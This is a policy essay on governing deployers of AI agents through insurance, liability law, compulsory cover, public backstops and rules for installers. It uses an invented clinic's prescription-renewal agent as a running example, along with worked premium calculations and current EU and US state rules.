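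*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurers can reduce the risks of AI as they reduced the risk of fire. Philadelphia's wooden houses often burned down in the 1700s, so in 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Later insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories and, in 1959, set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rated cars on crash safety and lobbied for airbags. Small AI vendors already buy insurance to reassure large customers, and they must adopt the insurer's required safeguards to get it.

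All three have a business interest in this argument. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and Trout consulted for it and has since joined. Their historical account also gives insurers somewhat too much credit. They say the highway institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but it didn't exist for the first 59 years of that century.

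Hurricane insurance offers better evidence that insurers can produce a standard that works. An institute funded by insurers wrote a building standard called FORTIFIED. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that a study in Alabama after Hurricane Sally found the standard had cut the frequency of losses by at least 55%. It is less clear whether insurers would have rewarded it on their own, because Alabama requires them to give coastal owners a discount for meeting it.

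### What insurers have done so far

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps AI losses into three groups: those insurers now explicitly cover, those they explicitly exclude, and those their policies don't mention. The industry calls the last group silent cover. AIUC's researchers estimate that it makes up more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The same article reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

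The exclusions began with the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the international standards body), which drafts standard wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions available for general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes descriptions of the exclusions from Verisk, the office's parent company.

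| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of the policy that covers products and finished work |

Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that the forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". That would include the clinic's agent and arguably even a tool like Epic's sepsis alarm. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose cover for a later claim on that job.

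These three forms probably wouldn't decide the claim about the broken hip, because general liability policies usually leave doctors' professional mistakes to malpractice insurance. But some insurers are narrowing professional cover too. W.R. Berkley wrote an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, intended for policies that cover professional errors and company directors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, points out that under this wording a business could lose its cover just because a claimant's lawyer mentions AI.

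Nobody seems to know how many policies contain an AI exclusion. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filings of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, with 2,369 in force, up from none a year earlier. An insurer that files in forty states adds at least forty to that count, and filing an exclusion doesn't oblige it to use one. AIG, for example, filed but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. In July the Verisk vice-president who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The figures in Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, are for filings rather than policies, though the headline may well be right.

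CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. It's too early to say how many insurers will use the exclusions.

Deployers can buy separate AI cover, but only in limited amounts. Armilla, a specialist firm, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out if an AI's error rate exceeds the rate agreed with the customer. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, which excludes a business that just uses ChatGPT.

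CSIS treats the $50 million ceiling as a sign of how thin the market is, which is right for large buyers such as a bank or a hospital chain. The four-doctor clinic would hardly need more than a few million, so it should care more about whether it can buy a policy at a sensible price.

The clinic can't recover much from the model's developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a clinic that spent $6,000 on the service in that time could recover at most $6,000 of a million-dollar loss. If the integrator downloaded an open-weight model for free, the licence usually disclaims liability. The clinic, the integrator and any insurers they have are left with the loss.

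### Withdrawal, or the first step towards a market

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States and that it is "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers eventually set conditions for covering cars and industrial accidents, but many are now securing the right not to cover AI at all. Most businesses can't operate without insurance, so CSIS regards an activity that nobody will insure as close to prohibited. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and Europe cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Ports would not accept uninsured ships, and Iran's exports collapsed.

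A port checks a tanker's insurance before it docks, but a clinic's landlord and bank will probably accept a policy that excludes AI. The clinic can go on using the agent, perhaps without knowing about the gap. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that businesses may discover such gaps only when they make a claim. The exclusion doesn't stop the agent or make it safer. A clinic that reads its policy carefully might take more care because its own money would be at risk, but losses beyond what it owns would give it no further incentive.

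The paper is more convincing about why insurers are nervous. Insurers use nine standard criteria to judge whether a risk is insurable. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of them outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on what the insurer can find out. An insurer often doesn't know which model a customer runs or whether the promised safeguards exist, so it can't charge a careful clinic less than a careless one.

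CSIS also says losses vary too widely for insurers to price, from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. That comparison is misleading because the settlement was over pirated books, and no clinic would face such a claim for renewing prescriptions. Losses from accidents at clinics should vary much less.

Many people in insurance see the exclusions as a first step toward separate AI cover. Twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. Verisk vice-president Joe Lam says that without exclusions, an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or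 unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow. CSIS, which quotes them, accepts that recent sales of AI cover partly support their view, but it regards the problem as structural and thinks private insurers can't absorb the largest shared losses alone.

In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned insurers against broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The small number of claims makes panic look unnecessary, but it also gives insurers little data for setting prices.

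The comparison with cyber insurance has two weak points. When insurers took cyber losses out of general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies. For AI, Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer under the state's usual rules) yet replaces the cover. The cyber market also took about twenty years to mature. If the AI market takes as long, it will mature around 2046, by which time most of the clinics installing agents now will have replaced them many times.

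### A thousand deployers and one model

Insurers most fear a single fault that hits all their customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance every year of an AI accident that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year for each deployer and $10 million a year for all of them together.

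If the accidents are independent, about ten happen in an average year, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. More than 20 accidents happen in fewer than one year in 600. An insurer with $10 million in premiums set aside for claims and $10 million of its own capital can therefore pay every claim in nearly every year.

Now suppose that every accident comes from one fault in a model that all the deployers share. In 99 years out of 100 nobody makes a claim, and in the remaining year all 1,000 deployers do, for a total of $1 billion. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is almost $100 million, and an insurer needs $990 million of capital to pay in full. If it had only the $20 million that was enough before, each deployer would get $20,000 towards a loss of $1 million.

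Investors want a return for putting capital at risk. If they want 8% a year on top of the money set aside for claims, the premiums look like this, leaving out the insurer's running costs:

| How accidents happen | Bad year the insurer prepares for | Capital needed besides the $10 million for claims | Yearly premium per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 accidents, $20 million | $10 million | $10,800 |
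| Ten models with unrelated faults, 100 deployers on each | One model fails, $100 million | $90 million | $17,200 |
| One model shared by all | 1,000 accidents, $1 billion | $990 million | $89,200 |

A deployer in the last row pays eight times as much as one in the first row for the same risk. Few would buy at that price, so insurers will tend to exclude the loss or cap what they pay. In the middle row, two or more models fail in the same year only about once in 230 years, so using a variety of models makes insurance far cheaper.

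A shared fault is also hard for insurers to price because it rarely produces claims. If accidents are independent, ten years produce about 100 claims, enough to estimate the risk fairly well. If deployers share one model, there is a 90% chance of no claims in ten years. During that time, an insurer that ignored the risk could undercut its rivals and look like the best-run company in the market.

Real cases lie between these extremes. A faulty model would probably hurt some clinics badly and others hardly at all. Insurers have faced this kind of problem before. The San Francisco earthquake and fires of 1906 wiped out all the profit that American insurers had made from underwriting since 1860, according to Crawford and Goh. Insurers had already begun inspecting cities for the danger of great fires, and within eighteen months of their first report 43 cities had spent $5 million on better defences.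 Insurers could also limit their losses from city fires by covering buildings in many cities, but covering clinics in many cities does not help if they all run the same model.

Deployment controls can help by limiting the cost of each failure. If the daily cap on the agent's renewals held each clinic's loss to $50,000, a fault in the shared model would cost $50 million, a loss an insurer could manage, instead of $1 billion. But if every clinic's cap came from the same gateway software, a flaw in the gateway could raise the total loss to $1 billion again. An insurer would therefore want to know who supplied both the gateway and the model.

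A bad update to a closed model can reach every clinic on the same morning. Clinics that use an open-weight model each decide when to change their copy, so a new fault should spread more slowly, but nobody can send a repair to all of them at once.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Scholars disagree about how well insurers reduce risk in general. In 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue collected examples of insurers enforcing safety codes, auditing customers and paying for research. Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers had underpriced risks to win business, failed to curb moral hazard or encouraged box-ticking. Both sides have real examples, so these can't settle what will happen with AI. Cyber insurance is a better test because, as with AI, the technology changes fast, its faults are hard to see, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers.

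*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a discouraging record for cyber insurance. Victims rarely had to report attacks other than leaks of personal data, and many didn't, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened. Insurers judged a customer's security mostly from long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that spent money on security often saved nothing on insurance. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

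They also had little evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because their own lawyers sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record so that nobody could use them in court. This lowers the chance of losing a lawsuit but does not help prevent another attack.

Trout replied to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), accepting much of this history but saying that cyber insurers have recently improved. He says they now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and agree on requiring controls such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that even a crude premium has some effect, because a company that does more risky business pays more.

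These are real improvements, and the login requirement is a plain rule like those electrical inspectors enforce. But they came late, and neither side compares attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar companies that had no insurance or a less demanding insurer. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether cyber insurers reduced the number of successful attacks.

AI insurers could avoid the worst of these mistakes by insuring specific installations against specific rules. Almost every deployer will answer yes to "Do you have human oversight?" on a questionnaire. If the insurer tests the cap with dummy renewals, it doesn't have to rely on the clinic's own account. But if the test takes a specialist a day and costs $2,000, it uses up a fifth of a $10,000 premium, and a rival can offer the same cover for less by skipping the test. Larger deployers will be worth inspecting. For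 small clinics, an insurer would do better to rely on a certified gateway that reports its own settings.

Both sides want governments to make companies share data on AI incidents, and so does CSIS. It suggests a voluntary scheme modelled on pilots' confidential reports of near misses, with compulsory reports for severe cases in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Getting companies to share this data is probably the most useful thing a government could do for insurers, and it would help inspectors and clinics even if insurers never used the data.

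One could accept Trout's whole argument and still doubt that insurance will do much for the safety of deployers such as clinics. He finds that insurers add least where risks are small or where customers can punish a bad product by going elsewhere, and most where accidents are catastrophic and companies are overconfident. His preferred remedy is a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes, which would make insurance a kind of source control.

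Insurers can sometimes estimate the risk of a catastrophe without a record of past losses. In the 1970s, they estimated that a nuclear reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, compared with once in 20,000 in a government report. The insurers were roughly right. But AI agents may be harder to price, because the model behind an agent changes often, whereas a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades and has inspectors on site.

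### When the victim is a stranger

Much of the fire insurance behind the early wiring rules covered the owner's own building. If an insured shop burned down, the insurer paid the owner even if nobody else was at fault, so every bad wiring joint that started a fire in an insured shop cost an insurer money. But fire insurers did little for the repairmen who died on New York's telegraph poles.

Many AI accidents are more like the second case. The clinic's insurer pays for the broken hip only if the patient has a legal claim against the clinic. She may never learn that software renewed her tablets, or may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer then pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent the next such accident. That is why comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) say that insurance "likely will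 not work without liability".

Insurance for factory accidents is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers knew whom they would have to pay, so they had a reason to send inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though changes in machines and working practices also contributed.

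Lawmakers have not done the same for AI. The European Union withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. An Ohio bill would limit liability for deployers and developers who pass a check by a licensed verifier. Courts would presume that they were not liable for the kind of harm the check covered, unless the victim had strong evidence of deliberate misconduct or of hiding risks. A patient hurt by an ordinary careless mistake at a verified clinic could lose in court. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers and calls the Ohio bill the model for a mature law. Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS research. Verification would give insurers better information, but by limiting liability, the Ohio bill would also remove much of their reason to use it.

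A rule that makes deployers pay regardless of fault could also make patients pay twice for insurance. A patient's health insurance may already cover a hip injury, and if the clinic must insure the same injury, patients end up bearing that cost too. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld makes this objection in an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, and argues that victims could be worse off overall even if the rule made AI somewhat safer. This is a good reason to start with narrow rules, such as one covering injuries from agents that prescribe drugs, rather than a rule covering every chatbot mistake.

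### Compulsory cover and public backstops

A right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay damages. An integrator with five employees and $50,000 can't cover a broken hip, let alone a death, and any harm beyond $50,000 costs it nothing. States had the same problem with drivers. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Utah's insurance requirement for companies in its AI programme is an early example of the same approach for AI deployers.

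Utah can enforce this because a company needs the state's agreement to run such a service. A rule for everyone who uses AI would be much harder to enforce, and people who only want to satisfy the law will look for the cheapest policy with the fewest questions. Trout himself considers a broad and shallow mandate the worse option. If insurers refuse to sell the cover, a mandate amounts to a ban unless the government sets up a pool that must accept every customer. Compulsory cover therefore makes most sense for a few dangerous uses that already need a licence or permit, where the law can also set minimum safeguards.

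It would not solve the problem of the shared model, so governments may have to cover part of the loss, as they have for other risks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let private insurers cover nuclear plants by limiting how much they would have to pay for a disaster. Britain created Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of terrorism cover, and the United States set up a similar scheme after September 11.

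In the example with one shared model, suppose the government pays everything above the first $100 million. Private insurers then need $99 million of capital instead of $990 million. If the government charges for its share of the expected loss, which is $9 million a year, the full cost per deployer falls from $89,200 to about $17,900. If it charges nothing, the cost falls to about $8,900, less than the $10,000 that each deployer's accidents cost on average. Taxpayers would then be subsidising clinics to depend on the same model as everyone else. A sensible scheme would charge for the government's share, with higher rates for the most widely used models.

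The nuclear scheme also has a layer between the insurers and the government. After a large accident, all reactor operators must contribute, which gives each a reason to care how the others behave. CSIS favours copying this, and cites a proposal by AIUC and others for about $500 million of private cover, with an industry pool in the low tens of billions above it. CSIS would prepare the law now but wait for better data before committing public money. That is reasonable, since without data nobody can say where the government's share should begin.

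CSIS acknowledges that America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while AI runs in millions of business processes. Open-weight models widen this difference. An insurance pool could bill OpenAI or Anthropic after a disaster, but a foreign developer that gave its model away might owe nothing under American law and have no American assets to seize. If such a model failed in a thousand clinics, the clinics, their integrators and hosts, or the taxpayer would have to pay.

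## Rules for those who install and operate AI

An investigator looking into the broken hip would eventually ask who had set up the agent. The same question after a house fire often leads to an electrician, who in most American states holds a licence that the state can take away. Any of four kinds of installer could have set up the clinic's agent, and an authority can enforce rules against some of them much more easily than others.

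| Who connects the agent | Could an authority find them? | Train them? | Inspect the work? | Ban them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An integrator the clinic hires | Yes, through its customers, though it may be abroad | Yes, if there is a settled skill to teach | Yes, at each customer | From work for regulated customers |
| The clinic's own staff | Only through the clinic | Through the clinic | Yes, once it knows the agent exists | Mostly by acting against the clinic |
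| The company that sells the clinic its record software | Easily | Less necessary, since a laboratory can test the product | Yes, once for all customers | It can stop sales |
| A person running a model alone | Only if they connect to something or cause harm | No | No | Only afterwards |

The record-software company is more like a hair dryer maker than an electrician, because if it adds a renewal agent to its product, every clinic gets much the same installation. An integrator does a different job for each customer, so somebody has to check each one.

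In-house staff are harder to reach with rules, and installing AI is getting easier for them. A doctor who can't program can download an open-weight model and ask an AI coding tool to write the connection to the ordering software, without anyone outside the clinic knowing.

European law has no separate category for installers. Under the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" is anyone who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for their own use. An integrator that builds a high-risk agent therefore has a manufacturer's duties, and a clinic whose staff build one from downloaded weights is both its provider and its deployer. Colorado's new law similarly also counts as a "developer" any business that deliberately changes an ordinary tool so that the tool falls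 under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Both laws regulate the system but set no rules on who may install it. The nearest thing to a general training requirement is the AI Act's duty to promote "AI literacy", which the EU weakened in July 2026. Companies used to have to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and added to the burden on small ones.

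Integrators also depend on what developers tell them. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider will get. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It's hard to see how this requirement will work for an integrator that downloaded a model's weights from a public repository and has never spoken to the developer.

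### The European duties and their dates

A deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must immediately report serious incidents, including any death or serious harm to health. National market surveillance authorities will do most of the checking.

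These duties overlap with several rules in the specimen code but contain few numbers, so the detail has to come from the provider's instructions. If the instructions don't mention a daily cap on renewals, a clinic can follow them fully without having one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Pittsburgh, by contrast, gave legal force to rules that insurers had already written.

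If the invented clinic were in Europe, the high-risk rules might not apply to its agent. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare and systems that sort emergency patients, but not systems that handle routine prescription renewals. The rules would cover the agent only if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Even then, an agent already in service in August 2028 would stay exempt until someone significantly changed its design. Wiring codes usually exempt old houses too, but agents change far more often than house wiring. Much will depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change, and the article on older systems doesn't settle that. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, however old they are.

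Some lighter duties are already in force. The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, they generally require a deployer who publishes a realistic fake video to label it.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to manage the systems' risks and assess their impact, which is about as close as an American state has come to a general code for installing AI. Businesses complained about the burden, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced the law before it took effect.

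Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must tell people that it uses such software and keep records for three years. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix the violation.

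These rights help someone whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan. They help much less with accidents, because people can get an explanation and a review only after an "adverse outcome", meaning a refusal, a restriction or worse terms. The patient who fainted got the tablets she had asked for, so she could not have used either right. Colorado also largely exempts organisations, including most clinics, that are covered by the federal health privacy law.

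The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. In the xAI case, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to act on any breach until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction. The order bars enforcement over any breach that occurs up to 14 days after that ruling, and it also covers the replacement law. Enforcement was still suspended in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

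The attorney general has also said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind the attorney general and that the state has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. At the same October hearing, the privacy group EPIC asked for stronger rules. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its request for an estimate is fair because no one can weigh the rules' benefits against their costs without one.

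California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold personal data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their income from selling or sharing data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They also apply only where software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. Those businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. A clinic with four doctors and six thousand patients would fall well below California's thresholds.

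So nobody has yet paid a penalty under the European high-risk duties or either state's new rules, because none of them has taken effect.

### Older rules that already apply

Much of the law that binds deployers today was written without AI in mind. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, for example, reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. This suggests that ordinary medical law might otherwise have stopped the company's AI prescription renewals. The state could therefore attach conditions to its permission, which lasts one to three years under the programme. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review of the results.

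In finance, the OCC's guide on agents isn't binding, but American lenders have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whatever software they use. The AI Act also relies on older rules, treating a bank that follows existing EU rules on internal governance as having met the duty to monitor its AI.

Aviation rules are stricter. An American airline can't carry paying passengers without a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, and it has to run a formal safety programme, which includes analysing the hazards of a new system or procedure before introducing it. An airline that wanted an AI agent to schedule repairs would have to do this analysis whichever model it chose. The agency can enforce the rule because there are few airlines and each could lose its certificate.

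Courts and regulators have also acted against deployers under laws that are not specific to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition to watch customers. The US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that false matches led staff to follow and accuse innocent people, and that the chain had not properly tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff.

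The Rite Aid case shows that an authority can ban a deployer from one use of AI without restricting the model itself. But the commission acted years after the chain began using the system, and against a company with thousands of shops. It might never notice a five-person integrator that did equally bad work in forty clinics.

### What deployers do in practice

There is little good evidence on whether deployers take the precautions these laws call for. In 2025 IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, and the software company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 professionals in 45 countries. About 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, and the figure was nearly 90% among organisations already using AI. About half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments.

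These figures probably overstate how much governance work the average deployer does, because people who work on governance are more likely to answer a survey about it. "Working on governance" could also mean anything from having a tested cut-off switch to having a policy that nobody consults. A lawyer can check whether a contract mentions human oversight, but usually can't tell whether the agent's login allows it to change a dose.

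The evidence is even thinner for open-weight models. Maor (2026) argues in an opinion article, *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, that many organisations adopt these models for their lower cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. The claim is plausible but would be difficult to measure. A repository can count downloads, but not how many users connect a model to anything important. In a useful audit, inspectors would choose clinics or small businesses at random, ask what their agents can access, and then try the forbidden actions, as the inspector in the specimen code does.

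### Licensing integrators

A licensing law would require people to pass an exam before connecting AI agents to certain systems. It would be most useful during a rush of inexperienced installers, as in Australia's insulation programme. Customers usually can't judge an installer's work. For example, an agent set up to renew prescriptions would renew them correctly on the first day whether or not its login also allowed it to change doses.

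Some of the skills integrators need are stable enough to test in an exam. Whichever model they install, competent integrators should know how to restrict a login, keep a log the agent can't edit, and separate the approval step from the agent. An exam on how a particular model tends to fail would quickly go out of date.

Licensing would also make installation more expensive, so some customers would do the work themselves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clinics hire an integrator and 100 set up their own agents. Professional installations cause an accident in 1% of clinics a year, and amateur ones in 3%, for a total of 9 + 3 = 12 accidents a year. A licensing law then cuts the professional rate to 0.8%.

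| Clinics that switch to doing it themselves | Accidents after professional work | Accidents after amateur work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 |

The law backfires if more than about 82 clinics switch, or 9% of those that used to hire someone. All the rates here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but whether the law backfires still depends on how many clinics switch. Switching is probably easier with AI than with wiring, because most people are afraid of an open fuse box and coding tools can't run cable through a wall.

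The studies of electricians don't help set these rates. Because they found no dependable effect of licensing on safety, they are also a poor basis for licensing a new trade, particularly one whose members can work from another country. A state that wanted to try it anyway should limit the licence to dangerous connections, such as those that let an AI prescribe drugs, and enforce it through the customers. A clinic's doctors, for example, have their own licences to lose, so they would have a strong reason to check the integrator's.

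### Inspection before first use

Utah requires doctors to check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each group of drugs, which is a real inspection before independent use. When the state's medical board asked for the programme to be suspended, the AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That was a reasonable answer about the first phase, but it didn't address what should happen afterwards.

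The method takes a small deployer a lot of time. If a doctor spends five minutes on each renewal, one group of drugs takes about 21 hours, and ten groups take 208. Doctronic can spread that work over many patients. Its founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of people in Utah might use the service in its first year. For ten groups, the four-doctor clinic would need more than five weeks of one doctor's time, and it would have to start again whenever the integrator changed the model.

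Inspecting the limits around the model takes much less work, since it can be done in an afternoon and doesn't have to be repeated for each new model. An inspector who visited 200 clinics a year could cover 1,000 clinics in five years, or five inspectors could do it in one. If every new model did require another visit and each clinic changed models four times a year, the same clinics would need 20 inspectors permanently. It makes sense for an outsider to inspect the limits once, and for the integrator to retest the agent after each change and keep the results where the inspector can see them.

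Under the AI Act, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess how a listed high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the authority, but they don't need its approval or an on-site inspection before using the system. The assessment may make careless deployers think about the risks, but they can still report oversight that they don't have.

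### Refusing to connect

British power companies had to be reasonably satisfied with a customer's wiring before they supplied current. AI deployers also need connections, though usually to several companies. The companies that control the systems an agent acts on are better placed to refuse a connection than the company that hosts the model. A host sees the traffic to the model better than what the agent does with the answers, and some clinics won't have a host.

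For the clinic, those are its record-software company and the network that carries prescriptions to pharmacies. American rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs already work much like a refusal to connect. An outside auditor or certifier must approve the software, and the prescriber must sign each prescription with two separate proofs of identity. A state could apply a lighter version to AI agents that renew prescriptions for ordinary drugs. The network would refuse an order unless the agent identified itself as an AI, sent the order through a certified gateway and named a responsible doctor.

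Payment firms have similar power. Card networks' contracts require shops to meet a security standard for card data, and a shop's bank can fine it or stop processing its payments. Payment firms could also require an agent that spends money to have its own credentials and a spending limit that it can't raise. The AI Act includes a limited refusal rule that bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU's database.

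This approach has a major advantage over licensing because a pharmacy network can apply it without knowing who set up the agent or whether the underlying model is open or closed. A doctor who built an agent over a weekend faces the same requirement as the largest integrator, when the agent could first affect a patient.

An agent that uses a doctor's login can get around the demand, because its requests look like those of a doctor who works very fast. The network could flag sudden jumps in volume, such as 400 renewals in a day from a login that usually sends 65, which are suspicious whoever is using it. Also requiring the doctor's fingerprint would stop most casual cases, though a determined doctor could still approve whatever the agent put on the screen.

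Some agents, such as Doctronic's, can work without access to a clinic's records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the state should make access to records from the patient's usual doctor a condition of the programme. Fuller records might reveal, for example, a stomach ulcer that makes a blood thinner dangerous. If a record-software company refused to connect such an agent, the agent could still operate, but its decisions might be based on less information.

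The companies that control connections may also abuse their position. A record-software company that sells its own renewal agent has an incentive to find fault with a rival's. Since 2016 American law has restricted "information blocking", which means unreasonably obstructing access to electronic health records, though regulators allow refusals on genuine security grounds. A rule on AI agents would have to fit within that exception or change it. The rule should hold the company's own agent to the same requirements as rivals' agents and entitle a rejected integrator to written reasons and a quick appeal.

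The British rule was easier to apply because it concerned only leaking current, which an instrument could measure. A pharmacy network can check a gateway's certificate almost as easily. But the network could not check whether a clinic's oversight was "meaningful", and if a law required it to, it would probably refuse too many agents or accept any whose clinic claimed to meet the standard.

### The case for registration

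Registration requires much less of an installer than licensing does. Anyone who connects an agent to prescriptions, payments or similar systems would tell an authority their name, where they installed it, and which model and gateway they used. If filing took an hour and cost $50, it would deter hardly anyone from hiring an integrator, and a doctor who built an agent for their own clinic could register too.

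In return, an authority could warn every affected clinic on the day someone found a dangerous fault in a model or gateway. These warnings matter most for open-weight models, whose developers don't know who is using them. If an inspector found that one integrator had given its agents far too much access, the authority could also find that integrator's other customers on its list and check them. Boston's inspectors had no such list when careless firms were hiding their wiring from them.

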